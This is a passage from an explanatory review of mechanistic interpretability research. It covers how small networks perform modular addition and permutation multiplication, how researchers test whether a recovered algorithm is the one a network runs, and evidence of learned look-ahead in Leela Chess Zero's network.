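A network can solve the task without following these formulas literally, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. To look for the method in the weights, Nanda and colleagues used Fourier transforms, which break a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were at all strong in the embedding, and later layers made significant use of only five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The weights from the MLP to the output read almost entirely from ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along the cosine direction for k = 14, the activations were approximately

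44.6 cos(w₁₄a)cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄a)sin(w₁₄b)

This is close to 44 cos(w₁₄(a + b)), as the second step requires. For each of the ten directions, the corresponding formula explained between 93% and 98% of the variation.

The researchers also tested the method by removing frequencies from the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five made its predictions much worse, but removing everything else improved them, cutting the loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with formulas that each used a single frequency, without changing the accuracy.

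This is unusually thorough evidence that the network adds angles. The evidence for how it multiplies, which is the hard part of the second step, is weaker. The neurons' outputs contain the products, but a ReLU neuron only adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, which doesn't by itself explain how the products are computed.

### What happens during grokking

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to check when in training the method appeared. They ran earlier versions of the network with only these frequencies in the output, and again with them removed.

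For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 epochs, it gradually formed the general method. Its performance on the training pairs depended increasingly on the frequencies, while its performance on new pairs stayed flat. After that, as the memorised solution disappeared, the network suddenly began to get new pairs right.

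The likely cause is weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. The angle method needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it once both fit the training data. The networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, and they took longer when weight decay was weaker. Barez and colleagues describe a related account, in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient general one. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", where a network that has generalised loses that ability.

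*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler two-layer network with p = 23. Once the network had memorised its training pairs, it also got those pairs right in reverse order, but it failed completely on pairs it had seen in neither order. The paper also explains why each neuron ends up with a single frequency. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts out strongest, and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights, grows fastest and comes to dominate.

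### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks always find the same method. They trained transformers with p = 59 and, in some of them, replaced the learned attention pattern with a constant one. Attention in these networks could only add the two input vectors, yet the networks still reached perfect accuracy. Zhong and colleagues call these networks' method the Pizza algorithm and say it had not been described before.

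The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circles but averages the two input vectors. On a clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and so do 12 and 4. The midpoint of each pair lies in the direction of 2. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4, but their midpoint lies towards 8, directly opposite 2. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the algorithm has to find which line the midpoint is on. The regions closest to each line look like pairs of opposite pizza slices.

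In symbols, the average is

(Eₐ + E_b)/2 = cos(wₖ(a − b)/2) × (cos(wₖ(a + b)/2), sin(wₖ(a + b)/2))

The network now has half the angle it needs, and it may be looking at the wrong end of the line. Absolute values solve both problems. They give the same result at opposite ends, and |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, so they can also double the angle. A ReLU network can compute an absolute value with two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The final score is

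score(c) = Σₖ |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

This is the Clock formula with an extra factor that depends on the distance between the inputs. In the example with p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the factor is 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 for the three frequencies. The right answer scores about 1.75 instead of 3, and the closest wrong answers, 1 and 3, score 0.22 instead of −0.5.

The algorithm fails when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite. Using several circles with different frequencies helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept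 three.

A later experiment by He and colleagues supports the role of absolute values. They trained a network with ReLU, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. The network still got every answer right with |x| or x², which give the same result for x and −x, but did no better than guessing with x or x³.

How the MLP doubles the angle is less clear. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed this step mainly by running the MLP on every input. It proposes that the MLP's neurons carry out a form of numerical integration, adding many small terms to approximate an integral. Zhong and colleagues did examine the weights of 44 neurons that served one of the circles in a related network without attention. They found that, for a point at angle t, the neurons' combined output closely followed 8 cos(2t + 2).

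### Telling the two algorithms apart

Since Clock and Pizza networks give the same answers, Zhong and colleagues used two internal measurements to classify them.

Gradient symmetricity compares the effects of small changes to the two input vectors. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the vectors, so the same change to either one has the same effect, and the measure should be close to 100%. The Clock algorithm multiplies the vectors together, so the effects differ. The main Pizza example scored 99.4% and the main Clock example 33.4%.

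Distance irrelevance measures how much the score of the right answer varies among pairs that are the same distance apart, relative to how much it varies over all pairs. A low value means the distance a − b explains most of the variation, as the extra factor in the Pizza formula predicts. The Pizza example scored 0.17 and the Clock example 0.85. When the researchers isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

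Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the learned attention pattern each transformer used, from none of it to all of it. Networks tended towards Pizza when they used little learned attention and towards Clock when they used more, with a fairly sharp transition between the two. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher level of attention. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width benefits the linear layers more than attention. They also obtained a Pizza network with ordinary attention by making it very wide, though it took several tries.

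These results cover only networks whose embeddings form circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. But when Zhong and colleagues applied a strict test for circles to the transformers they trained, only 34% of the one-layer models and about 6% to 12% of the deeper ones passed. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the algorithms of those networks for future work.

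### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and Pizza algorithms are versions of one method that resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose the modulus is 91, which is 7 × 13. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If it leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

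A prime modulus has no smaller factors to use, but a network can do something similar with its frequencies. With a modulus of 66 and a frequency of 11, adding 6 to a number moves it one full turn, so all numbers with the same remainder when divided by 6 land on the same point. With a modulus of 67 and the same frequency, adding 6 moves a number 66/67 of a turn, almost back to where it started. A neuron that responds most strongly to some number c therefore responds nearly as strongly to c + 6 and c − 6, and a little less to c + 12 and c − 12. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and only the right answer scores highly in all the groupings.

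McCracken and colleagues' theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If the frequencies are random, the number required for a good gap between right and wrong answers grows only with the logarithm of the modulus p. For p = 113, their theorem implies that six random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the gap exceeds 0.6 for every wrong answer. In their experiments, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs. However, MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding used about p/2 frequencies. Adding an embedding or another layer reduced the number sharply, and the researchers don't know why.

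The researchers had started with a stronger hypothesis, that networks would learn the actual theorem whenever the modulus has suitable factors. With a modulus of 66, the networks favoured frequencies that divide it exactly. But they often learned only one such frequency, along with others that don't divide 66. Neurons for both kinds of frequency also behaved much alike, so the researchers loosened the hypothesis.

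The looser account explains why several frequencies work well together and roughly how many a network needs. It covers both algorithms partly because it leaves out how the network gets from two angles to the angle of their sum, which is the step where they differ. The two algorithms could be the same at this level of description and still differ at a finer one. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets also explain how networks learn multiplication in other groups, where earlier accounts conflicted.

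### Do trained networks use the Clock algorithm?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the Clock algorithm doesn't occur naturally in these networks. They looked at the values that enter the MLP's nonlinear step. If attention already computed the angle of the sum, these values should form a circle for each frequency, with each pair's position depending only on its sum. If attention only added the vectors, the values should fill a disc.

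They found the disc in both the trained Clock and Pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had released. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, they found almost no difference in this respect between learned and constant attention. Networks that received the two vectors side by side, instead of added together, produced a doughnut-shaped surface. The disc is a flattened version of this surface.

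This seriously challenges the claim that learned attention performs the multiplication. But a shared disc in the first layer doesn't alone explain why the finished networks scored so differently on gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. The study also shares its two lead authors with the Chinese Remainder account, so it isn't independent support for that account.

Other groups' results support parts of this account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also found single-frequency neurons in a network that added pairs of remainders, one modulo 3 and the other modulo 5. He et al. showed mathematically that a network that adds its input vectors and squares the result raises the scores of two wrong answers, 2a and 2b. With a = 5, b = 4 and p = 7, these are 3 and 1, the wrong answers that scored closest to the correct one in the Pizza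 example. However, their network adds the input vectors by design, so it can't show what learned attention would do.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) tested a network that receives images representing a and b and generates an image representing their sum. Its attention layer contained the separate cosines and sines, and their products appeared in the input to a later nonlinear step. This is closer to the Clock algorithm, though the architecture is very different. Researchers agree that many of these networks place numbers on circles and score candidates with a sum of cosines, but they disagree about how the networks add the angles.

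### Reading a binary adder by hand

*Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, a blog post, describes a network small enough for one person to read its weights directly. The network adds two 8-bit numbers, whole numbers from 0 to 255 written as eight binary digits. Sums above 255 wrap around, starting again from zero, so this is also modular addition, with a modulus of 256.

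The programmer removed layers and neurons and found that the network could still learn to add perfectly with three layers and 422 parameters. He had expected it to learn a circuit of logic gates like the one in a computer chip, which adds one digit at a time and passes carries along, and thought it might need at least eight layers to handle a long chain of carries.

At first he could not interpret even 422 numbers. He noticed that many were close to round values such as 0.5 or −0.25, so he rounded those periodically during training and let the network adjust. A pattern emerged in the first layer. One neuron, for example, had weights of about 0.19, 0.39 and 0.73 on three successive digits of the first number, nearly the same weights on the matching digits of the second, and weights near zero on the rest.

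Each weight is roughly double the one before, just as each binary digit is worth twice the one before. Summing the weighted inputs therefore adds the two numbers, or the parts of them that the neuron receives, and represents the result as a single quantity. As with Haiku's rough estimate, this sum already includes any carries. Electronic devices called digital-to-analog converters use the same doubling to turn digits into a voltage.

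The network still has to turn this quantity back into digits. When the programmer plotted the outputs of first-layer neurons against increasing inputs, he saw waves that repeated every 4, 8 or 32 numbers. Binary digits also repeat as you count up. The lowest digit switches at every number, the next at every second number, and the next at every fourth, so a wave with the right period roughly matches one digit of the answer. The later layers combine these waves where necessary and push the results towards −1 or 1, which stand for 0 and 1.

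The programmer's choices probably encouraged this solution. He designed the first layer's activation function, which was shaped like one period of a flattened sine wave. The network found much the same solution when he replaced that function with an actual sine, but he doesn't report testing ReLU in that layer. The rounding also made the weights easier to read than those of an ordinary trained network. He inferred the method from the weights and plots, without ablations like those Nanda and colleagues used. The evidence is therefore good for the neurons he examined but less complete for the whole network.

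## How can one tell that a recovered algorithm is the one the network runs?

Two groups of researchers studied the same small network on the same task, combining permutations (ways of reordering a set of items), and disagreed about its algorithm. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network multiplies matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated their setup and concluded in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that the network sorts permutations into classes called cosets. Both methods give the right answers, so the network's accuracy couldn't show which one it used.

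### Multiplying permutations with matrices

Three cards in a row can be reordered in six ways. One leaves them alone, three swap two cards, and two move every card one place left or right, with the end card going round to the other end. Doing one reordering after another always gives one of the six, and each can be undone. A set of operations like this is called a group, and this one is S₃. The main experiments used S₅, the group of all 120 reorderings, or permutations, of five items. The network receives two permutations, a and b, and has to output their product ab, the result of doing b and then a.

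A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their product. For S₃, if the cards sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix can describe. This representation is irreducible, meaning it doesn't split into smaller ones. A simpler representation is the sign, which is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others.

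Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) in an irreducible representation ρ, multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate answer c by

score(c) = tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr ρ(abc⁻¹)

Here c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ leaves everything in place, and its matrix has the largest possible trace. In S₃, the trace is 2 for the right answer, 0 for the three candidates that differ from it by a swap, and −1 for the other two. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the method becomes the Clock algorithm.

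In their main S₅ network, traces from two representations, the sign and a four-dimensional one called "standard", explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. The embeddings had room for 120 dimensions but used only 17, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a 4×4 matrix. When the researchers removed the part of the MLP's activations that matched the standard matrix of ab, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that matched the separate matrices of a and b made no difference.

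### Multiplying permutations with cosets

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the permutations that leave the first card in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset. For example, the permutations that move the first card to position 3 form a coset.

Suppose b moves the first card to position k, and a moves the card in position m to position 3. The product ab then moves the first card to position 3 only if k = m. A neuron can test this by adding m from one input and −k from the other, which gives zero when they match. A ReLU neuron also outputs zero when m − k is negative, so a second neuron must compute k − m. If either neuron is active, the product doesn't move the first card to position 3, and the output weights can lower the score of every candidate that would move it there. With one such test for every pair of starting and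 final positions (25 pairs in S₅), the correct product is the only candidate whose score is never lowered.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, and compared each neuron with every subgroup. More than 99% of the neurons showed at least some sign of treating the members of a coset alike, and in most of them the contribution from each input was almost constant within each coset. Removing the neurons without this pattern reduced accuracy in only two of the S₅ networks, to 98% and 99%. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied any matrices except the 1×1 matrices of the sign representation.

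They also argued that most of the evidence for matrices fits cosets equally well. In S₃, for example, each candidate can be given one point for every card it puts in the same place as ab does. The right answer scores 3, the candidates one swap away score 1, and the other two score 0. Subtracting 1 gives 2, 0 and −1, which are the traces. The network's scores could therefore match the traces even if the network only counted shared cosets.

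### Combining the two explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both research teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. Their explanation uses ρ-sets, which are sets of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. The three corners of the triangle are one example, because every rotation or reflection in S₃ moves each corner onto a corner. For the standard representation of S₅, the set is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

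The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors in the set. Each neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b and applies ReLU. Since a and b only rearrange the vectors, summing over all pairs gives, up to a constant factor,

score(c) = −Σ (p · Rq) ReLU(v · p − v · q)

where p and q run over the set, v is a fixed vector that the network has learned, and R is the matrix for a⁻¹cb⁻¹. If c is right, R changes nothing.

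If each corner of the triangle is at distance 1 from the centre, the dot product of a corner with itself is 1, and with another corner it is −½. Pairs with p = q contribute nothing, because their ReLU value is zero. For the right answer, each remaining pair adds half its ReLU value to the score. For a wrong answer, R moves some corner q onto a different corner p, and that pair subtracts its full ReLU value. The right answer therefore scores highest, even though no neuron multiplies two matrices.

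Chughtai and colleagues observed that each neuron's input is a combination of entries from one representation's matrices, and Stander and colleagues observed that this input is constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron has both properties exactly when it fits their description of a single neuron. Their explanation also accounts for a puzzling result in the original study, that networks learn the second four-dimensional representation of S₅ much less often than the standard one. The second one's smallest ρ-set has ten vectors instead of five, so it needs at least 100 neurons instead of 25.

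### What ablation can show

Both research teams had supported their explanations with ablations, which test whether a component matters but not what it computes. In the group networks, the same neurons matched both the matrices and the cosets, so removing them would hurt performance under either explanation.

Stander and colleagues also made more targeted changes. For example, reversing the sign of one input's contribution should stop the two contributions from cancelling, while reversing both signs should do no harm. The results fitted the coset explanation. But Wu and colleagues then made the same changes to networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the trivial ones (zero alone, and the whole group), so those networks can't use the coset method. The results were much the same:

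| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Stander and colleagues counted the last result against the matrix explanation, which doesn't predict it. But the result also appears in networks without cosets, so it is poor evidence for the coset explanation. A successful prediction supports an explanation only to the extent that rival explanations predict something else.

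### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Interchange interventions test what a component computes. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x + y + z, and a researcher thinks a group of neurons represents x + y. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and again on 4, 5, 7, then copies those neurons' activations from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If the neurons represent y + z instead, it should change to 1 + 12 = 13.

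The theory behind this test is causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and others have applied to neural networks. It requires a mapping from the network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if running the network and then translating its activations gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm, even after interventions. Researchers usually test this by swapping activations between random pairs of inputs. They report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Because a variable may be spread over many neurons, they can also use gradient descent to search for the directions that represent it.

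This test can reject an algorithm that has the right outputs but the wrong intermediate steps, which comparing outputs can't do. However, it can distinguish between competing explanations only if they disagree about an intermediate variable. In the group networks, copying the entire hidden layer from another input pair would give that pair's product, whichever explanation is right.

The test also leaves out any part of the network that the researcher hasn't mapped to a variable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over whether interventions such as this swap can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network normally works. Defenders of the search method replied that its explanations are still useful for predicting and controlling the network.

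### Causal scrubbing

In causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, researchers change everything that shouldn't matter under their hypothesis and check that the network still performs well. In the addition example, they could replace the activations for x + y with those from an input where x = 0 and y = 3, because the sum is still 3. At the same time, they would replace the activations for z with those from another input where z = 3, and the activations of supposedly irrelevant neurons with those from any input. The output should still be 6.

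Scrubbing tests the whole hypothesis at once, including the assumption that the remaining neurons are irrelevant. A large drop in performance means the hypothesis has left out something important. But scrubbing is poor at detecting hypotheses that include too much. Suppose the hypothesis is that the neurons represent x and y separately, when they represent only the sum. The replacement activations must then come from inputs with the same x and the same y. These inputs also have the same sum, so the neurons' values hardly change and the false hypothesis passes.

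### Proofs of accuracy

Wu and colleagues used a stricter test, which Jason Gross and others had developed on a network that finds the largest of four numbers. They turned each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs gives the exact accuracy on S₅ but requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should allow a shorter calculation, for example by showing that many inputs are equivalent.

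The program works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds every other score in the idealised network. The ρ-set explanation makes this margin the same for every input, so one run is enough.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
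4. It counts the input pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of these right.

The program's guarantee holds even if the explanation is false. A false explanation gives an idealised network that differs greatly from the real one, which makes the guarantee low.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. The ρ-set program took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but gave no accuracy guarantee for about half. Inspection showed that 45 of the 100 networks departed from the explanation, for instance because v varied across neurons. For the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The program based on cosets gave no guarantee for any network.

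A high guarantee is strong evidence that an explanation has captured most of what makes the network accurate. It doesn't prove that the explanation is unique, since a different one might also give a high guarantee. A guarantee of zero is harder to interpret. For the ρ-set explanation, it revealed real gaps that ablations might have missed. But the coset explanation also scored zero, even though it is correct about individual neurons. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they turned the coset explanation into a program.

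### Many explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can ever single out one explanation. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data could determine its parameters uniquely. They applied this idea to explanations of networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR (true if exactly one input is true). The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

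Researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. When they interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. One neuron can have several interpretations. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its value can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "true", but AND if we count only 2 as "true".

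Interchange interventions didn't single out one algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested two formulas for XOR and found 159 ways to map their variables onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each formula. In further experiments with networks trained on various logic gates, they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

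These totals overstate the number of different algorithms because they count the same algorithm separately each time it appears in a different set of neurons. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to rule out a wrong interpretation. In a larger test, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. This suggests that the problem persists with more complex data, although those layers were tiny. Despite these limits, the two XOR formulas show that a perfect interchange score doesn't guarantee a unique algorithm.

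### Mappings that do the network's work

Causal abstraction has a further weakness if researchers may choose any mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables. If a layer's activations are different for every input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can use them to compute any variable in any algorithm, even if the network computes nothing of the kind. A match is then no evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

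*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that causal abstraction is vacuous unless researchers restrict the mapping between the algorithm and the network. In one demonstration, nonlinear mappings achieved an interchange accuracy of over 80% on networks with random weights, which hadn't learned anything. Most researchers avoid this problem by assuming that networks represent variables linearly, but a linear search could miss a variable that is represented in some other way.

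### How to choose between explanations

One response is to restrict the mapping anyway and look for independent reasons for the restriction. Untrained networks are a useful control, because if a type of mapping can find the algorithm in random weights, finding it in a trained network is little evidence that the network runs it. Simplicity is a less helpful criterion. Méloux and colleagues couldn't single out one explanation by choosing the smallest circuit, and they ask why one extra node should rule out a completely different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria that also account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out. The proofs for the group networks partly do this, because any weight that the explanation gets wrong can lower the guarantee.

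Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to make new predictions. Sharkey and colleagues count successful prediction of a network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, as one form of understanding. Researchers studying line breaks in Haiku partly met this standard by using their explanation to find characters that disrupted the model's counting. When two algorithms always give the same output as each other, as Clock and Pizza do, researchers have to find an internal difference or predict something about training instead. Wu and colleagues' explanation passes a test about training, because the sizes of the ρ-sets match the order of how often networks learn each representation of S₅.

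It may also be reasonable to accept several explanations. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, matrices and cosets are compatible descriptions of a neuron. However, this doesn't make every claim in the dispute compatible. A claim about what the network represents, such as that the hidden layer contains enough information to recover the matrix of ab, can be true even if the network doesn't multiply the matrices of a and b as one of its steps.

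Someone who wants to predict when a network will fail needs to know the procedure it really uses, but someone who wants to learn a method for the task can check the method directly. For example, Chughtai and colleagues proved that multiplying matrices and comparing traces finds the product of any two elements of a finite group, given a representation that assigns a different matrix to each element, and their proof holds whether or not any network works that way.

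## Do game-playing networks look ahead, and how?

Looking ahead in a game means considering possible later moves when choosing the current one. Most strong chess programs do this with hand-written search code that tries out sequences of moves and compares the results. A neural network can also choose a move from the current position alone, in a single forward pass. Only experiments can show whether that pass involves look-ahead.

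A probe can show that the network represents a later move. An intervention can support the stronger claim that the network's current choice depends on that move, as with the rhymes that Haiku plans. To show that a network searches, which is a stronger claim still, researchers would have to find a procedure inside it that produces possible continuations, evaluates them and chooses between them.

### Search by outside code

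AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero works in the same way. For any position, its network outputs a policy, which is a probability for each legal move, and a value, which is a prediction of the game's outcome. To choose a move, the engine repeats these steps:

1. It follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves that have a high policy probability or have led to good positions so far.
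2. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network there.
3. It passes the resulting value back along the line and updates its estimate for each move.

The engine then plays the move it has tried most often from the current position. The network evaluates only one position at a time, while the code applies the rules, stores the tree and compares the lines.

Without the search code, a bot can still play the policy's top move. One that did this with a Leela network earned a rating above 2600 in fast games on the website Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

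As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), training pushes the policy of Leela's network to match the share of visits that each move received in a search. The network must therefore predict in one pass the result of a search through many positions. Some internal look-ahead would help with this, but so would a large collection of heuristics, such as a preference for knight moves that attack two pieces at once.

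### Future moves in Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It scores a move from the final activations at the move's starting and ending squares. The researchers guessed that it also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

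In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move looks like a blunder unless one foresees the rook move.

To find positions like this, they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line. They discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller network gave more than 10% probability to one of the solver's moves, because simple heuristics might be enough to find that move. Of the rest, they kept those in which Leela gave each of the solver's moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. This left 22,500 puzzles.

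They then made a corrupted copy of each puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. The change had to make Leela rate the winning move much lower but hardly affect the smaller network's rating of it. They patched the corrupted copy's activations into Leela's run on the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the fall in the log odds of the winning move, ln(p/(1 − p)).

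As expected, the altered square mattered most in early layers. In late layers, the most important square was the one where the first move lands, which is where the network reads off the move's score. In the middle layers, the square where the follow-up lands (h4 in the example) became important. At layer 10, patching that square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares with no special role, patching the most influential one in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

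Jenner and colleagues also looked for attention heads that carry this information, and one in layer 12, called L12H12, stood out. Like every head in the network, it has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. They set to zero only the weight that lets the first move's landing square receive information from the follow-up's landing square. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the winning move by over 1.5. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

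Other heads seem to work out what the follow-up would achieve. Of the network's 360 heads, 78 attend mostly along the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. When the follow-up was a rook move, the researchers blocked the information that the rook heads moved from its landing square to any square except the one the rook came from. The network could still represent the rook's arrival but not what the rook would attack from there. They did the same for knights and bishops, using puzzles whose lines continued beyond the follow-up. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for a different piece made little difference.

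Finally, they trained a probe to find the follow-up's landing square. It gives each square y the score

score(y) = h_yᵀ M h_f + c

where h_y is the activation vector at that square, h_f is the vector at the first move's landing square, and the matrix M and constant c are learned. An attention head scores pairs of squares in much the same way. After layer 12, the probe's top choice was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. This accuracy applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and in which the opponent has one obvious reply.

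Patching and probing together provide good evidence that Leela represents the follow-up and uses it to choose its first move, but it is unclear how general this is. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Most of the effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles, where the special link in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of the head's weights. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle and say they don't know what algorithm produces the look-ahead.

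### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied look-ahead in the same network over longer lines of play. He used Jenner and colleagues' puzzles for lines of three and five moves, and another 2,200 puzzles for lines of seven. These counts include both players' moves, so the seventh move is the solver's fourth.

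Leela represents moves more weakly the further ahead they are. Probes became less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh they did only slightly better than on a random network. Patching the seventh move's landing square had a small effect, so Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. For the fifth move, the effect of patching ranged from strong to barely visible, depending on which moves in the line landed on the same square.

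Sorting the puzzles this way also clarified what L12H12 does. It is most active when the opponent moves to the square where the solver has just moved, and the solver then moves somewhere else. This pattern can come at the start of the line or two moves later. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, matters more when it doesn't. In three-move puzzles where every move lands on a different square, patching any single head had little effect. The network may spread the work over many heads in these positions, or it may rely less on look-ahead.

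Probes could also locate the opponent's replies with high accuracy, but patching the squares where those replies land had no significant direct effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Cruz thinks the network may use the information less directly.

To look for something closer to search, Cruz selected puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and in which each line continued predictably on different squares from the other. Of about 4 million puzzles, 609 qualified. When he patched the square where one line's follow-up move lands, the other line's first move often became more likely.

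This shows that the network represents more than one possible future and that both affect its output. It is weaker evidence that the network compares those futures. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so lowering one move's score makes the others more likely. L12H12 also appeared to handle the two lines without carrying information from one to the other.

Cruz acknowledges that he can't tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might learn that a capture near the king often leaves a particular square open to a rook, and give that square weight without working through the moves in order. Researchers have shown that Leela represents future moves and uses them in some tactical positions, but they have not identified a search procedure.

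### When Leela finds the winning move but plays another

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann and colleagues examined which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. To do this, they left out everything later layers add to the residual stream, kept the normalisation steps, and passed the result to the policy output.

They had these shortened networks play one another. The rating rose from 351 with no layers to 1,117 with twelve of the fifteen layers and 2,268 with all fifteen. Networks cut off at early layers still didn't choose moves at random. In one puzzle, as layers were added, the preferred move changed from a greedy capture to a check, then to a quiet rook move, and finally to the correct knight sacrifice.

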